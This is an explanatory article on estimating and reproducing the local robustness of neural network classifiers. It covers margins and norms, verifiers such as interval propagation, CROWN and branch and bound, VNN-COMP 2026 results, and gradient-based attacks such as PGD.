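# Estimating the local robustness of neural network predictions, and reproducing the estimates

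## What does it mean for one prediction to be locally robust?

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. Its prediction for that input is locally robust if every sufficiently small change to the input leaves the predicted class unchanged. This property concerns only one input and its immediate surroundings, so the same network can be robust around one photograph of a cat but not around another.

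Interest in the subject dates from the early 2010s. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), Battista Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade a trained classifier by computing a suitable disturbance of the input, and Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers. Szegedy's group named the disturbed inputs adversarial examples. People who write proofs about networks tend to call them counterexamples, meaning allowed nearby inputs on which the prediction changes. Test accuracy doesn't reveal them, because it measures only how often a network is right on undisturbed inputs.

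### Scores, margins and distances

Inside the classifier, the last layer computes one number per class, the class scores F₁(x), …, F_k(x), and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. For an input x whose correct class is y, the margin is

m(x) = F_y(x) − max F_j(x), with the maximum over all classes j other than y.

The margin is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. We learn little from the margin's size alone, because scores have no fixed scale. Doubling every score doubles every margin without changing any prediction. Local robustness depends on how far the input has to move before the margin turns negative.

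Measuring how far an input has moved requires a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. The two common norms are ℓ2, the straight-line length of the change (the square root of the sum of squares), and ℓ∞, the largest change to any single number in the input. An ℓ∞ limit of ε lets every number move by up to ε at the same time. An ℓ2 limit applies to the combined change, so larger changes to some numbers leave less room for changes to the others.

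CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the input is a list of 3,072 numbers. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and most code first divides these values by 255. The usual ℓ∞ limit is ε = 8/255, about 0.0314. Under this limit, a value stored as 120 can move to anywhere between 112 and 128, and each of the other 3,071 values can independently move up or down by as much as 8. *SORA* (2026) uses this limit for most of its datasets but lowers it to 3/255 for greyscale images of tissue, because larger distortions might change the true label.

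Such changes are not always imperceptible, though authors often describe them that way. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) measured attacks at 8/255 using LPIPS, a learned score for how different two images look. The attacks averaged 0.067, compared with 0.006 for re-saving the image as a near-lossless JPEG and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. A careful viewer could see the change on a minority of images.

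A value of ε is meaningless without a norm. An ℓ∞ change of size ε can have an ℓ2 length of up to √d · ε, where d is the number of inputs; for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, that is about 1.74. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore makes the norm and the radius part of the specification. The specification should also include the scale of the input. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) measures ε after preprocessing. If the preprocessing also divides each colour value by a standard deviation of, say, 0.25, an ε of 8/255 lets each colour value in the stored image change by only 2 on the 0–255 scale.

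### A verdict, a radius and a probability

Researchers use the phrase "local robustness" for three things. "Robustness indicator" is the umbrella term for all three and for averages of them.

The most common definition is a yes-or-no property at a fixed ε. The network is robust at x if every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε gets the same predicted class as x. For a correctly classified input, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reduces this to whether the smallest margin within ε is positive, in which case no counterexample exists.

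The robustness radius, which does not require a fixed ε, is the distance from an input to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the infimum (greatest lower bound) of all ε at which a counterexample exists. The radius determines whether the prediction is robust at any given ε, except possibly when ε equals the radius, where the top two scores may tie.

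The failure probability is the chance that an input drawn at random from a stated distribution around x is misclassified. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, contrast this kind of number with the yes-or-no definition. Their score is the chance of no failure, and they count an error only when the network's confidence in the wrong class reaches a threshold. So a failure probability depends on the distribution and on what counts as a failure, as well as on ε and the norm.

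In all three cases, a prediction can be stable but wrong. Brau and colleagues stress that a proof of robustness establishes only stability; a confidently mistaken network stays mistaken throughout the neighbourhood. In *PRBench*, a benchmark for failure probabilities, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found what looks like a confusion of stability with correctness in published code, which included misclassified images when it scored robustness. The usual convention gives a misclassified input no credit.

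A network with two inputs, x1 and x2, is small enough to work out by hand. Let the correct class have the constant score 1, and let the only other class have the score relu(x1 + x2) + relu(x1 − x2), where relu(t) is t when t is positive and 0 otherwise. Then

m(x) = 1 − relu(x1 + x2) − relu(x1 − x2).

At the input (0, 0) the margin is 1 and the prediction is right. Now allow an ℓ∞ change of size ε, so that x1 and x2 each range from −ε to ε. Since relu(t) is the larger of t and 0, the sum of the two relu terms is always the largest of four candidates: 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2, and (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2), which is 2·x1. None of the four can exceed 2ε, and the point (ε, 0) reaches 2ε. The smallest margin within ε is therefore exactly 1 − 2ε. It is positive for ε below 0.5 and negative above, so the robustness radius is 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 the two classes tie.)

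At ε = 0.6, the prediction is not robust, and the radius is still 0.5. The failure probability is the chance that a point drawn uniformly from the square of half-width 0.6 is misclassified. The misclassified part of the square has area 0.13 out of 1.44, so the probability is about 9%.

### How a network can pass on noise and fail on the worst case

A random draw has a fair chance of finding the error when there are two inputs, but almost none when there are 3,072. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, and it classified 94.85% of the test images correctly. For each of those images they drew 100 random changes, uniform within ε = 8/255. On average, 97.64% of the draws left the prediction correct, and for 89.82% of the images at most one of the 100 draws failed. They then ran AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, at the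 same ε, and 0.0% of the images were still classified correctly.

A linear margin shows why a worst-case change can do much more harm than random noise within the same limits. Suppose m(x) is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, with all d weights equal in size. The worst ℓ∞ change pushes every input by ε in the harmful direction, so all d contributions add up. Random noise pushes some inputs in the harmful direction and others in the helpful one, so most of the effect cancels. If the noise is uniform within the same limits, the worst-case drop in the margin is √(3d) times the standard deviation of the random drop. With d = 3,072 that factor is 96, so random sampling will not find the worst case in practice. For ℓ2 changes, *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that linear classifiers tolerate random noise about √d times as large as the worst-case change.

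Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, turn this into a bound on the failure probability. Let the boundary between two classes be flat near x, at ℓ2 distance r, and draw points uniformly from a ball of radius R ≥ r around x. The chance of landing on the wrong side is at most

½ · (1 − r²/R²)^(d/2).

With noise twice as long as the distance to the boundary, the bound is 0.375 for two inputs and less than 10⁻¹⁹² for 3,072.

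They also tried it on real networks, trained to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. An attack succeeded on about 90% of the test images. Around each of those images, they drew 2,000 random changes of up to twice the length of the smallest successful attack, and only 0.17% of the images failed at least once. But the flat-boundary picture has limits. At ten times the attack's length, about 41% of the images failed at least once, where the bound would allow roughly one in 5,000. Either real boundaries bend a good deal at that range, or they lie closer than the attack found.

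Which quantity matters depends mostly on where the disturbances come from. Levy and Katz argue for the probability, since aviation regulators certify engines that are known to fail at some tiny rate. That seems right when nobody is choosing the disturbance, as with a scratch on a camera lens. But the distribution then has to resemble the disturbances that really occur, and independent noise on 3,072 colour values does not look much like a scratch. If someone is choosing the disturbance, the relevant figure is 0.0% rather than 97.64%.

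### Bounds from two sides

A four-way comparison can't give the radius for a large network, so in practice people look for upper and lower bounds. An attack searches for a counterexample. If it finds one at distance 0.6, the radius is at most 0.6. If it finds none, the radius could still have any value, because, as Kaulen and colleagues note, attacks are heuristic and can miss counterexamples.

Lower bounds come from a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no counterexample exists within ε. A proof at ε = 0.4 means the radius is at least 0.4. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) lists the possible results as 1 for a proof, −1 for a counterexample and 0 for an inconclusive run. An inconclusive run, like a failed attack, leaves the bounds unchanged.

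A proof of robustness at one ε also holds at every smaller ε, and a counterexample at one ε also rules out robustness at every larger one. Binary search can therefore narrow down the radius by repeatedly testing a value in the middle of the remaining interval and moving one end according to the result. Elsaleh and colleagues used this method on 1,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, with a small fully connected network, to try to find each radius to within 0.001. Their baseline verifier reached that precision for 160 images within the time limit, and their improved version did so for 185. Even on this small network, most inputs were left with a wider interval.

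Most published tables omit the intervals and instead count verdicts over a test set at one fixed ε. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which an attack found no counterexample within ε. Certified accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proved robust. The true share of inputs that are both correctly classified and robust lies between these two figures, because a proof guarantees that an input is robust, a counterexample shows that it isn't, and inputs with neither are undecided. Usage varies, and Brau and colleagues define robust accuracy as this true share, which no attack can establish.

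Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, give an example in which the undecided part is large. On one MNIST network, a verifier that needs less compute certified 14% of the inputs, and one that needs more certified 22%. Running the first verifier on all the inputs and the second on those left uncertified brought the total to 36%. The upper bound was 48%, so the true share of robust inputs is between 36% and 48%. The network was the same in every run, so the certified accuracies of 14% and 22% depended largely on the verifier.

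People use these shares to estimate how robust a network is in general, but *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) states explicitly that verdicts on a set of inputs guarantee nothing about the neighbourhoods of unseen inputs.

### What counts as getting the same result

A robustness figure is reproducible if other people can get it using the same networks, inputs, code and settings. "The same networks" means networks with the same trained weights, not just networks trained the same way.

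Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) reviewed 101 papers in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* and found that the field uses "repeatability", "reproducibility" and "replicability" interchangeably. They adapt definitions from the Association for Computing Machinery, under which a different team reproduces a result with the original code and data, and replicates it with its own code or data. In *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) reserve "replicable" for work on new data and call a finding "robust" when it still holds after re-implementation, which could be confused with the local robustness of a prediction. Because usage varies, it is clearer to describe what a team did than to rely on these terms.

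Rerunning the same code on the same weights checks that the authors reported everything that matters and that the number in the table came from the program they released, but not that the program is correct. A bug that weakens an attack will weaken it again on another computer, and the rerun will produce the same inflated robust accuracy. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) makes the general point that rerunning increases the chance of getting the same result but does not make that result correct.

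Re-implementing the method from its written description and running the new program on the old weights can expose such a bug, but this is much harder. In one attempt cited by Pineau and colleagues, 63.5% of the results from 255 machine-learning papers could be replicated. The rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply, though authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to help.

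Repeating the study with retrained networks tests whether the figure holds for the training method or only for the particular network that one training run produced. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, did this with ten networks per dataset that differed only in their random seed. A retrained network can give a different figure even if the original was calculated correctly.

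The quantity being estimated determines how closely two results for the same weights should agree. For example, intervals of 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.45 to 0.7 for the same radius are compatible, and together they narrow it to between 0.45 and 0.6. Estimated failure probabilities should match to within sampling error, which is not small with 100 draws per image, because each failure then changes the estimate by one percentage point. Two runs of a randomised attack may give different robust accuracies without either being faulty. Each valid counterexample still counts, so pooling them gives a tighter upper bound on the true value. But if one team has a proof of robustness at some ε and another has a valid counterexample at the same ε, for the same input and weights, the proof is wrong.

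## How does a verifier prove that no nearby input changes the prediction?

Even the two-input network has infinitely many allowed inputs around (0, 0), so a verifier can't check them one by one. Instead it calculates a number that the margin never falls below anywhere in the allowed region. If this lower bound is positive, no counterexample exists. With ten classes, the verifier bounds the score difference F_y(x) − F_j(x) for each of the nine wrong classes j.

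The bound doesn't have to be tight. If the true minimum margin is 0.2 and the verifier computes a bound of −0.2, it fails to prove robustness, but the bound is still correct. A verifier is sound if it never reports that a prediction is robust when it is not, and complete if it settles every case given enough time. All the methods below are sound in theory, though bugs and rounding errors can make an implementation unsound. They differ in how close the bound comes to the true minimum and how much computation they need.

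### Intervals

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, tracks a lower and an upper bound on every neuron's value. If a neuron computes z = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b, and each x_i lies between l_i and u_i, the lower bound on z uses l_i where the weight w_i is positive and u_i where it is negative. The upper bound does the opposite. A ReLU turns a range [l, u] into [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)]. Repeating these two steps layer by layer takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

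In the two-input network, the ReLUs receive z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. Both range from −2ε to 2ε, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 2ε, and

m(x) ≥ 1 − 2ε − 2ε = 1 − 4ε.

This proves robustness for every ε below 0.25, which is half the true radius. The bound is loose because z1 reaches 2ε only when x2 = ε, while z2 reaches 2ε only when x2 = −ε. Separate intervals for z1 and z2 don't record that both depend on the same x2.

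The bounds lose precision in this way at every layer of a deep network, and the final range is often too wide to prove anything. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) chose a loss and training schedule that made the network adapt until its interval bounds were tight. Their networks had the best certified accuracy of the time on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The verifier still needs a tighter method for a network that somebody else has already trained.

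### Straight lines in place of ReLUs

Minimising a linear function over a box or a ball is easy, and in a plain ReLU network only the ReLUs stand in the way. Once a ReLU's input z has a known range [l, u], there are three cases. If l ≥ 0, then relu(z) = z throughout the range. If u ≤ 0, then relu(z) = 0. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU bends inside the range, and the literature calls it unstable. An unstable ReLU still obeys three linear inequalities:

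relu(z) ≥ 0

relu(z) ≥ z

relu(z) ≤ u · (z − l) / (u − l)

On a graph these enclose the ReLU in a triangle, with a top edge that runs straight from (l, 0) to (u, u).

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced a fast way of using such lines, called CROWN. For each unstable ReLU it keeps the top edge as an upper line and uses a single lower line αz, with a slope α between 0 and 1. It then works backwards from the margin:

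1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last layer of ReLUs.
2. Replace each ReLU that has a negative weight by its upper line, and each ReLU that has a positive weight by its lower line. The result can only be lower than the true margin.
3. The margin now has a lower bound that is linear in the layer before. Repeat until only the inputs are left, which gives m(x) ≥ a·x + c for some list of weights a and some constant c.
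4. Minimise over the allowed region around the original input x₀. The minimum is a·x₀ + c − ε‖a‖, where ‖a‖ is the sum of the absolute weights for an ℓ∞ limit and their straight-line length for an ℓ2 limit.

The ranges [l, u] have to be known beforehand, and CROWN gets them by running the same procedure on the earlier layers first.

In the two-input network l = −2ε and u = 2ε, so the upper line is z/2 + ε. Both ReLUs enter the margin with a minus sign, which gives

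m(x) ≥ 1 − (z1/2 + ε) − (z2/2 + ε) = 1 − 2ε − x1 ≥ 1 − 3ε.

Here x2 cancels, as it could not with intervals, and the proof now works for every ε below 1/3. The same steps handle an ℓ2 limit. The inputs to the ReLUs then range over ±√2·ε, the bound becomes 1 − (1 + √2)ε, and the proof works for ε below about 0.414. (The true ℓ2 radius is also 0.5.)

An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gave the upper and lower lines the same slope. CROWN chooses the lower slope separately for each neuron, and Zhang, Weng and colleagues report certified radii up to 26% larger as a result. On a network with over 10,000 neurons, CROWN took about a minute per input on a single processor core. It also handles smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid by bounding the curve with suitable lines above and below.

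Any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, so α-CROWN adjusts all the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. The search can stop at any point because every intermediate setting is sound. For example, relu(z) − z/2 equals |z|/2, so its true minimum for z between −2 and 2 is 0. The lower bound is −1 with α = 0 or α = 1, and exactly 0 with α = ½.

In the two-input network, α-CROWN does no better than CROWN. Both ReLUs have negative weights, so only the upper lines matter and there is no slope to adjust. Solving a linear program with the full triangles also gives 1 − 3ε, but takes more computation. At (ε, 0), z1 and z2 both equal ε, so each ReLU outputs ε, but its upper line is at 1.5ε. Given these ranges, no method that encloses each ReLU separately can do better than the triangle.

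Tighter relaxations link several neurons together. The best-known example is semidefinite programming, which also constrains products of neuron values but takes a lot of computation. In the MNIST experiment by Maleki and colleagues, a semidefinite verifier alone took 156 minutes. Running a linear verifier first, and the semidefinite one only on the inputs that remained uncertified, took 72 minutes and certified more inputs. The semidefinite verifier should in principle have proved everything the linear one did, but it failed to converge on some inputs.

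Other tools propagate a shape forwards through the network instead of propagating linear bounds backwards. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. Different neurons can share multipliers, so a zonotope records that z1 and z2 both depend on x2. An unstable ReLU adds one new multiplier to cover the gap between two parallel lines. On the two-input network this gives 1 − 3ε again. A star set also has a centre and directions, but its multipliers can be subject to any linear constraints. The verifier can therefore split a star exactly where a ReLU bends and propagate both pieces, but it has to solve linear programs to compute the bounds.

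### Exact encodings

Another approach describes the network exactly and leaves the search to a general-purpose solver. A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an unstable ReLU with input z and output y, one variable a that must be 0 or 1 is enough:

y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ u · a

y ≤ z − l · (1 − a)

These constraints force y = z when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. The two-input network needs two such variables. The solver minimises the margin over all four combinations and returns exactly 1 − 2ε, so the proof works up to the true radius. The solver usually starts by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which reduces the constraints to the triangle from before. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) is the usual reference for the encoding. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification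 of Deep Neural Networks* extends it to prove several similar inputs robust at once, which cut the total analysis time by a factor of 2.3 on average.

A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold together. The verifier gives it the network's equations, the limits on the input and the condition that the margin is not positive. Any solution is a counterexample, so the desired result in many tools is, confusingly, "unsat", which means that no counterexample exists, while "sat" means that the solver found one.

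Exact verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so every known exact method can take exponential time in the worst case. Zhang, Weng and colleagues report that Reluplex, an early SMT verifier, could take several hours to find the radius for one input to a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 neurons.

### Branch and bound

Most current verifiers combine fast bounds with exact case analysis. In branch and bound, the verifier first tries to prove robustness with a relaxation. If the lower bound isn't positive, it picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem into one branch with z ≥ 0 and one with z < 0. In each branch that ReLU is linear and needs no relaxation. The verifier bounds both branches, discards those with a positive lower bound and splits the rest again.

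At ε = 0.4 the two-input network is robust, but CROWN's bound is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. Splitting on z1 gives two branches:

- Where z1 < 0, the margin is 1 − relu(z2). The upper line for relu(z2) gives a bound of 1 − 2ε = 0.2, and this branch is finished.
- Where z1 ≥ 0, the margin is 1 − z1 − relu(z2), and the bound is still −0.2. The verifier splits again, on z2. With z2 ≥ 0 the margin is 1 − 2·x1, which is at least 0.2. With z2 < 0 it is 1 − z1, which is also at least 0.2.

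All three remaining pieces have positive bounds, so the prediction is robust at ε = 0.4. For general ε, the lowest bound after both splits is 1 − 2ε, which is the exact minimum.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin | Proves robustness for |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 − 4ε | ε < 0.25 |
| CROWN, α-CROWN, triangles, zonotope | 1 − 3ε | ε < 1/3 |
| Mixed-integer program, or branch and bound on both ReLUs | 1 − 2ε | ε < 0.5 |

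In this example the verifier minimised over the whole square, using the fact that the ReLU had become linear but not the conditions z1 ≥ 0 or z2 < 0 themselves. In larger networks the conditions matter, but CROWN cannot include them. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that a split may then fail to tighten the bounds at all. Linear programming solvers can include the conditions, but they are slow and hard to run on graphics processors (GPUs).

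*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) solved this with Lagrange multipliers, introducing a number β ≥ 0 for each split neuron. It subtracts βz from the function to be minimised on a branch with z ≥ 0, and adds βz on a branch with z < 0. Neither change can increase the function on its branch, so the minimum over the whole region remains a valid lower bound for that branch. Gradient ascent then searches for the β values and slopes α that raise the bound the most.

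To see what β does, suppose that a later layer needs a lower bound on x1 in the branch where z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0. The square alone gives −ε. But z1 + z2 = 2·x1, so in this branch x1 can't be negative. With β = ½ for both neurons,

x1 − ½·z1 − ½·z2 = x1 − ½(x1 + x2) − ½(x1 − x2) = 0,

and the bound rises from −ε to 0. The multipliers can also close branches that contain no inputs at all, on which plain CROWN would keep splitting. On standard tests this made branch and bound up to a thousand times as fast as versions that relied on linear programming, mostly because GPUs can bound many branches in parallel. A user who stops it early still gets a valid bound, namely the lowest one among the branches so far.

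The order of the splits greatly affects the running time. One common rule, BaBSR, quickly estimates how much each split would improve the bound and chooses the split with the largest estimated improvement. Another, filtered smart branching, takes a few of the top candidates and computes the bounds for them. A verifier can also split the input region into smaller boxes. This works well with five inputs but badly with thousands, so *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* splits ReLUs instead.

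With n unstable ReLUs there can be up to 2ⁿ branches. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes bound tightening mainly as a way to limit the growth of this tree. A larger ε makes the proof harder because it widens the triangles and makes more ReLUs unstable. The number of neurons in a network is therefore a poor guide to how hard a proof will be.

### Three outcomes, and the search for a radius

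A run ends in a proof, a counterexample or neither. At ε = 0.6, the branch with both ReLUs active has the margin 1 − 2·x1, which is lowest at x1 = 0.6. The verifier can run the network on (0.6, 0), where the margin is −0.2, and report a counterexample. It has to run the network because the relaxation can give a negative margin where the network's margin is positive. At ε = 0.4, before any splitting, the relaxation also reaches −0.2, at (0.4, 0), because of its upper lines, but the network's margin there is +0.2.

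Many tools look for counterexamples with an attack before they attempt a proof, since finding one makes the proof attempt unnecessary. Branch and bound on its own can be slow to find one. *FocusBranch* (2026) explores its tree level by level so that it can bound many branches together, but this delays the deep branches where a counterexample may turn up quickly, so its evaluation runs other tools first. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) instead builds the search into the verifier. Alongside the lower bound, it solves a nonlinear program that keeps the exact relation between each ReLU's input and output, which gives an upper bound on the minimum margin. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this upper bound was markedly tighter than the one from projected gradient descent, a standard attack.

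The third outcome, "unknown", has two causes. An incomplete verifier, such as CROWN without branching, may end with a bound below zero and has no further steps to run. A complete verifier may reach the user's time limit, so how often it returns "unknown" depends partly on that limit. Neither case is evidence that the prediction is fragile.

The result of a binary search for the radius depends on which of these verifiers it calls. Suppose the radius in the two-input network is known to lie between 0 and 0.7. A complete verifier proves robustness at 0.35, finds a counterexample at 0.525, and proves robustness at 0.4375 and 0.48125. After four calls the radius lies between 0.48125 and 0.525, and after ten the interval is narrower than 0.001. Interval propagation, which is incomplete, returns "unknown" at 0.35, and a program that treats this as a failure and searches lower will converge on 0.25.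 This is a valid lower bound, but a careless author might report it as the radius.

Successive calls repeat a lot of work, and Elsaleh and colleagues try to avoid some of it by reusing earlier results. When their verifier rules out a branch, it records the combination of ReLU states as a conflict. In the two-input network, for instance, no counterexample exists where both ReLUs are inactive, because the margin there is 1. A combination ruled out at one ε is also ruled out at every smaller ε, since the smaller region lies inside the larger one, but it may not be ruled out at a larger ε. Bisection moves both up and down, so each call reuses conflicts only from earlier calls with a larger ε. A fast logic solver then checks every new branch against these conflicts.

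In their test on 1,000 MNIST images, reuse cut the average time per image from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds. The verifier recorded about 107 conflicts per image, and these closed a branch or fixed a ReLU's state only about eight times. The saving is worthwhile, but most of the searches still didn't finish, even though the network had just two hidden layers of 256 neurons.

### The tools, and how they compare

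The best evidence on current tools comes from an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirteen tools, which the organisers ran on rented machines of equal cost. Each test instance consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. The main track had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks. Many are local robustness questions about images, but others concern aircraft collision avoidance, power grids or database software.

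A correct proof or counterexample scores 10 points, an "unknown" or a timeout scores zero, and a wrong answer loses 150. A tool that guesses therefore gains points on average only if it is right more than 93.75% of the time. The organisers then rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100 and no tool gets less than zero, and add up each tool's scores across benchmarks.

| Tool (place) | Main method | Score | Proofs | Counter-examples | Settled |
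|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN (1) | Linear bounds with α and β, branch and bound | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% |
| vibecheck (2) | Linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programs, branch and bound | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% |
| PyRAT (3) | Zonotopes, branch and bound | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% |
| NeuralSAT (4) | SMT-style search with learned conflicts | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% |
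| NNV (5) | Star sets | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 59.0% |
| CORA (6) | Zonotopes, splitting of inputs and neurons | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 | 52.7% |
| SuperSimple (9) | Attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN without branching | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 46.0% |

α,β-CROWN grew out of the line of work described above. It adds cutting planes (extra linear constraints that tighten the relaxation) and switches to mixed-integer programming on smaller networks. Its team also proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, which might look like an advantage, but its lead over vibecheck is about the same on the other 17.

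Developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. Surprisingly, it finished within 3% of a verifier with years of research behind it, and it received no penalties for its answers in the main track. The methods it combines were mostly in the literature already, so its result is probably stronger evidence of how quickly people can now build a good verifier than of new ideas in verification.

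NeuralSAT would have finished third, ahead of PyRAT, if wrong answers had earned no points instead of a penalty. It settled 963 of the 1,080 instances in safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, but 86 other answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, so the penalties left it with a score of zero for the benchmark.

SuperSimple is a useful baseline. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, which suggests that branching matters much more for proofs. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. For example, the CIFAR-100 benchmark's creators had removed the images that plain CROWN could prove robust, and SuperSimple proved none of the rest.

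### What verifiers still can't settle

Verifiers have improved greatly on small networks. The aircraft networks in the competition have five inputs and 300 neurons, like the one on which Reluplex could need hours, and the original verification runs on them took from seconds to days. In 2026 the top three tools each settled all 186 of these instances within a limit of 116 seconds. The overall figure of 93.8% is slightly inflated, though, because almost a third of all instances come from safeNLP, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters. Without those instances, α,β-CROWN's share drops to 90.9%.

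Networks in the main track range from about 100 parameters to 138 million in VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. Size alone did not determine the outcome. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 instances on VGG-16, where some of the properties allow only one pixel to change, which probably leaves most of the ReLUs stable. On two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, it proved 123 of 200 instances. The other 77 were more than a third of all the instances it failed to settle. These transformers have two or three layers and classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and their properties allow input changes of only 1/255.

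Transformers are hard to verify partly because of their activation functions. Splitting a ReLU leaves two straight pieces, and after enough splits the problem is exactly linear. Softmax, which transformers use to weight different parts of the input, and the products that follow it are still curved after splitting, so each branch still needs a relaxation. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, but it also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The transformer benchmark excluded images with known counterexamples, so the competition had little chance of catching a false proof there.

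No tool proved robustness for any of the 45 instances on the binarised traffic-sign networks, whose weights and activations are limited to +1 and −1. But α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of them, so a proof was possible for at most nine.

The remaining failures are mostly on image classifiers. α,β-CROWN left 40 of 200 instances unresolved on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, 23 of 200 on Tiny ImageNet, and 28 of 180 on a set of fully connected networks with short time limits. Exact verification is also limited under other norms, such as ℓ0, where an attacker may change a few inputs by any amount. *FocusBranch* covers ℓ0 changes, but its evaluation stops at networks with thousands of neurons because the number of possible combinations grows so fast.

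Even networks trained for provable robustness can be hard to verify. One benchmark uses six image classifiers trained using interval bounds, and α,β-CROWN settled 38 of its 60 instances. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark, deliberately chose many hard cases. On the full test sets, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, only 5% of the 60,000 runs timed out, but the rate varied a lot between networks. For one CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, the verifier certified 35.49% of the images and timed out on 1.34%, so the true share of correct and robust predictions is between 35.49% and 36.83%. For a wider network at ε = 2/255, it certified 60.28% and timed out on 14.33%, so the true share is uncertain by about 14 percentage points.

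The narrow interval at 8/255 comes with lower accuracy on undisturbed test images. That network classifies only 57.19% of them correctly, compared with 94.85% for the ordinarily trained ResNet-18 that failed on every image under attack.

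## How does an attack search for the nearest wrong answer?

An attack tries inputs one after another until it finds one where the margin is negative, whereas a verifier bounds the margin over all allowed inputs at once. Anybody can check the attack's result by running the network on that input and measuring its distance from the original. The search can therefore use random guesses and approximate gradients, which may cause it to miss a counterexample but can't make a counterexample invalid.

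*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks into two families. A fixed-ε attack lowers the margin as far as it can without changing the input by more than ε. A minimum-change attack looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong prediction. On the two-input network, a perfect fixed-ε attack with ε = 0.6 would return a point such as (0.6, 0), where the margin is −0.2. A perfect minimum-change attack would return a point just beyond distance 0.5.

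A fixed-ε attack gives robust accuracy at one ε. A minimum-change attack gives an upper bound on each input's radius. One run covers every ε, because robust accuracy at ε is the share of correctly classified inputs whose counterexample is farther than ε from the input.

### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks follow the gradient of a loss, a quantity that should grow as the prediction gets worse. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each input number increases. Software computes it with one forward and one backward pass through the network, much as in training. For now, let the loss be −m(x).

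Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, called projected gradient descent (PGD) the most popular attack of its time. Aleksander Madry and colleagues had established it two years earlier. For an ℓ∞ limit it works like this:

1. Pick a starting point, either the original input x₀ or a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current point x.
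3. Update every input number by the same step size α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient: x ← x + α · sign(g).
4. Project back into the allowed region. Any number that has moved more than ε from its original value returns to the limit, and any number outside the valid range for images returns to the nearest valid value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, keeping the point with the highest loss.
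6. If no point changed the prediction, restart from a new random point.

For an ℓ2 limit, the update follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole change to length ε if it is longer. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single ℓ∞ step of size ε from the original input. This step would be the worst change within the limit if the margin were exactly linear. The margin of a real network is not linear, so PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

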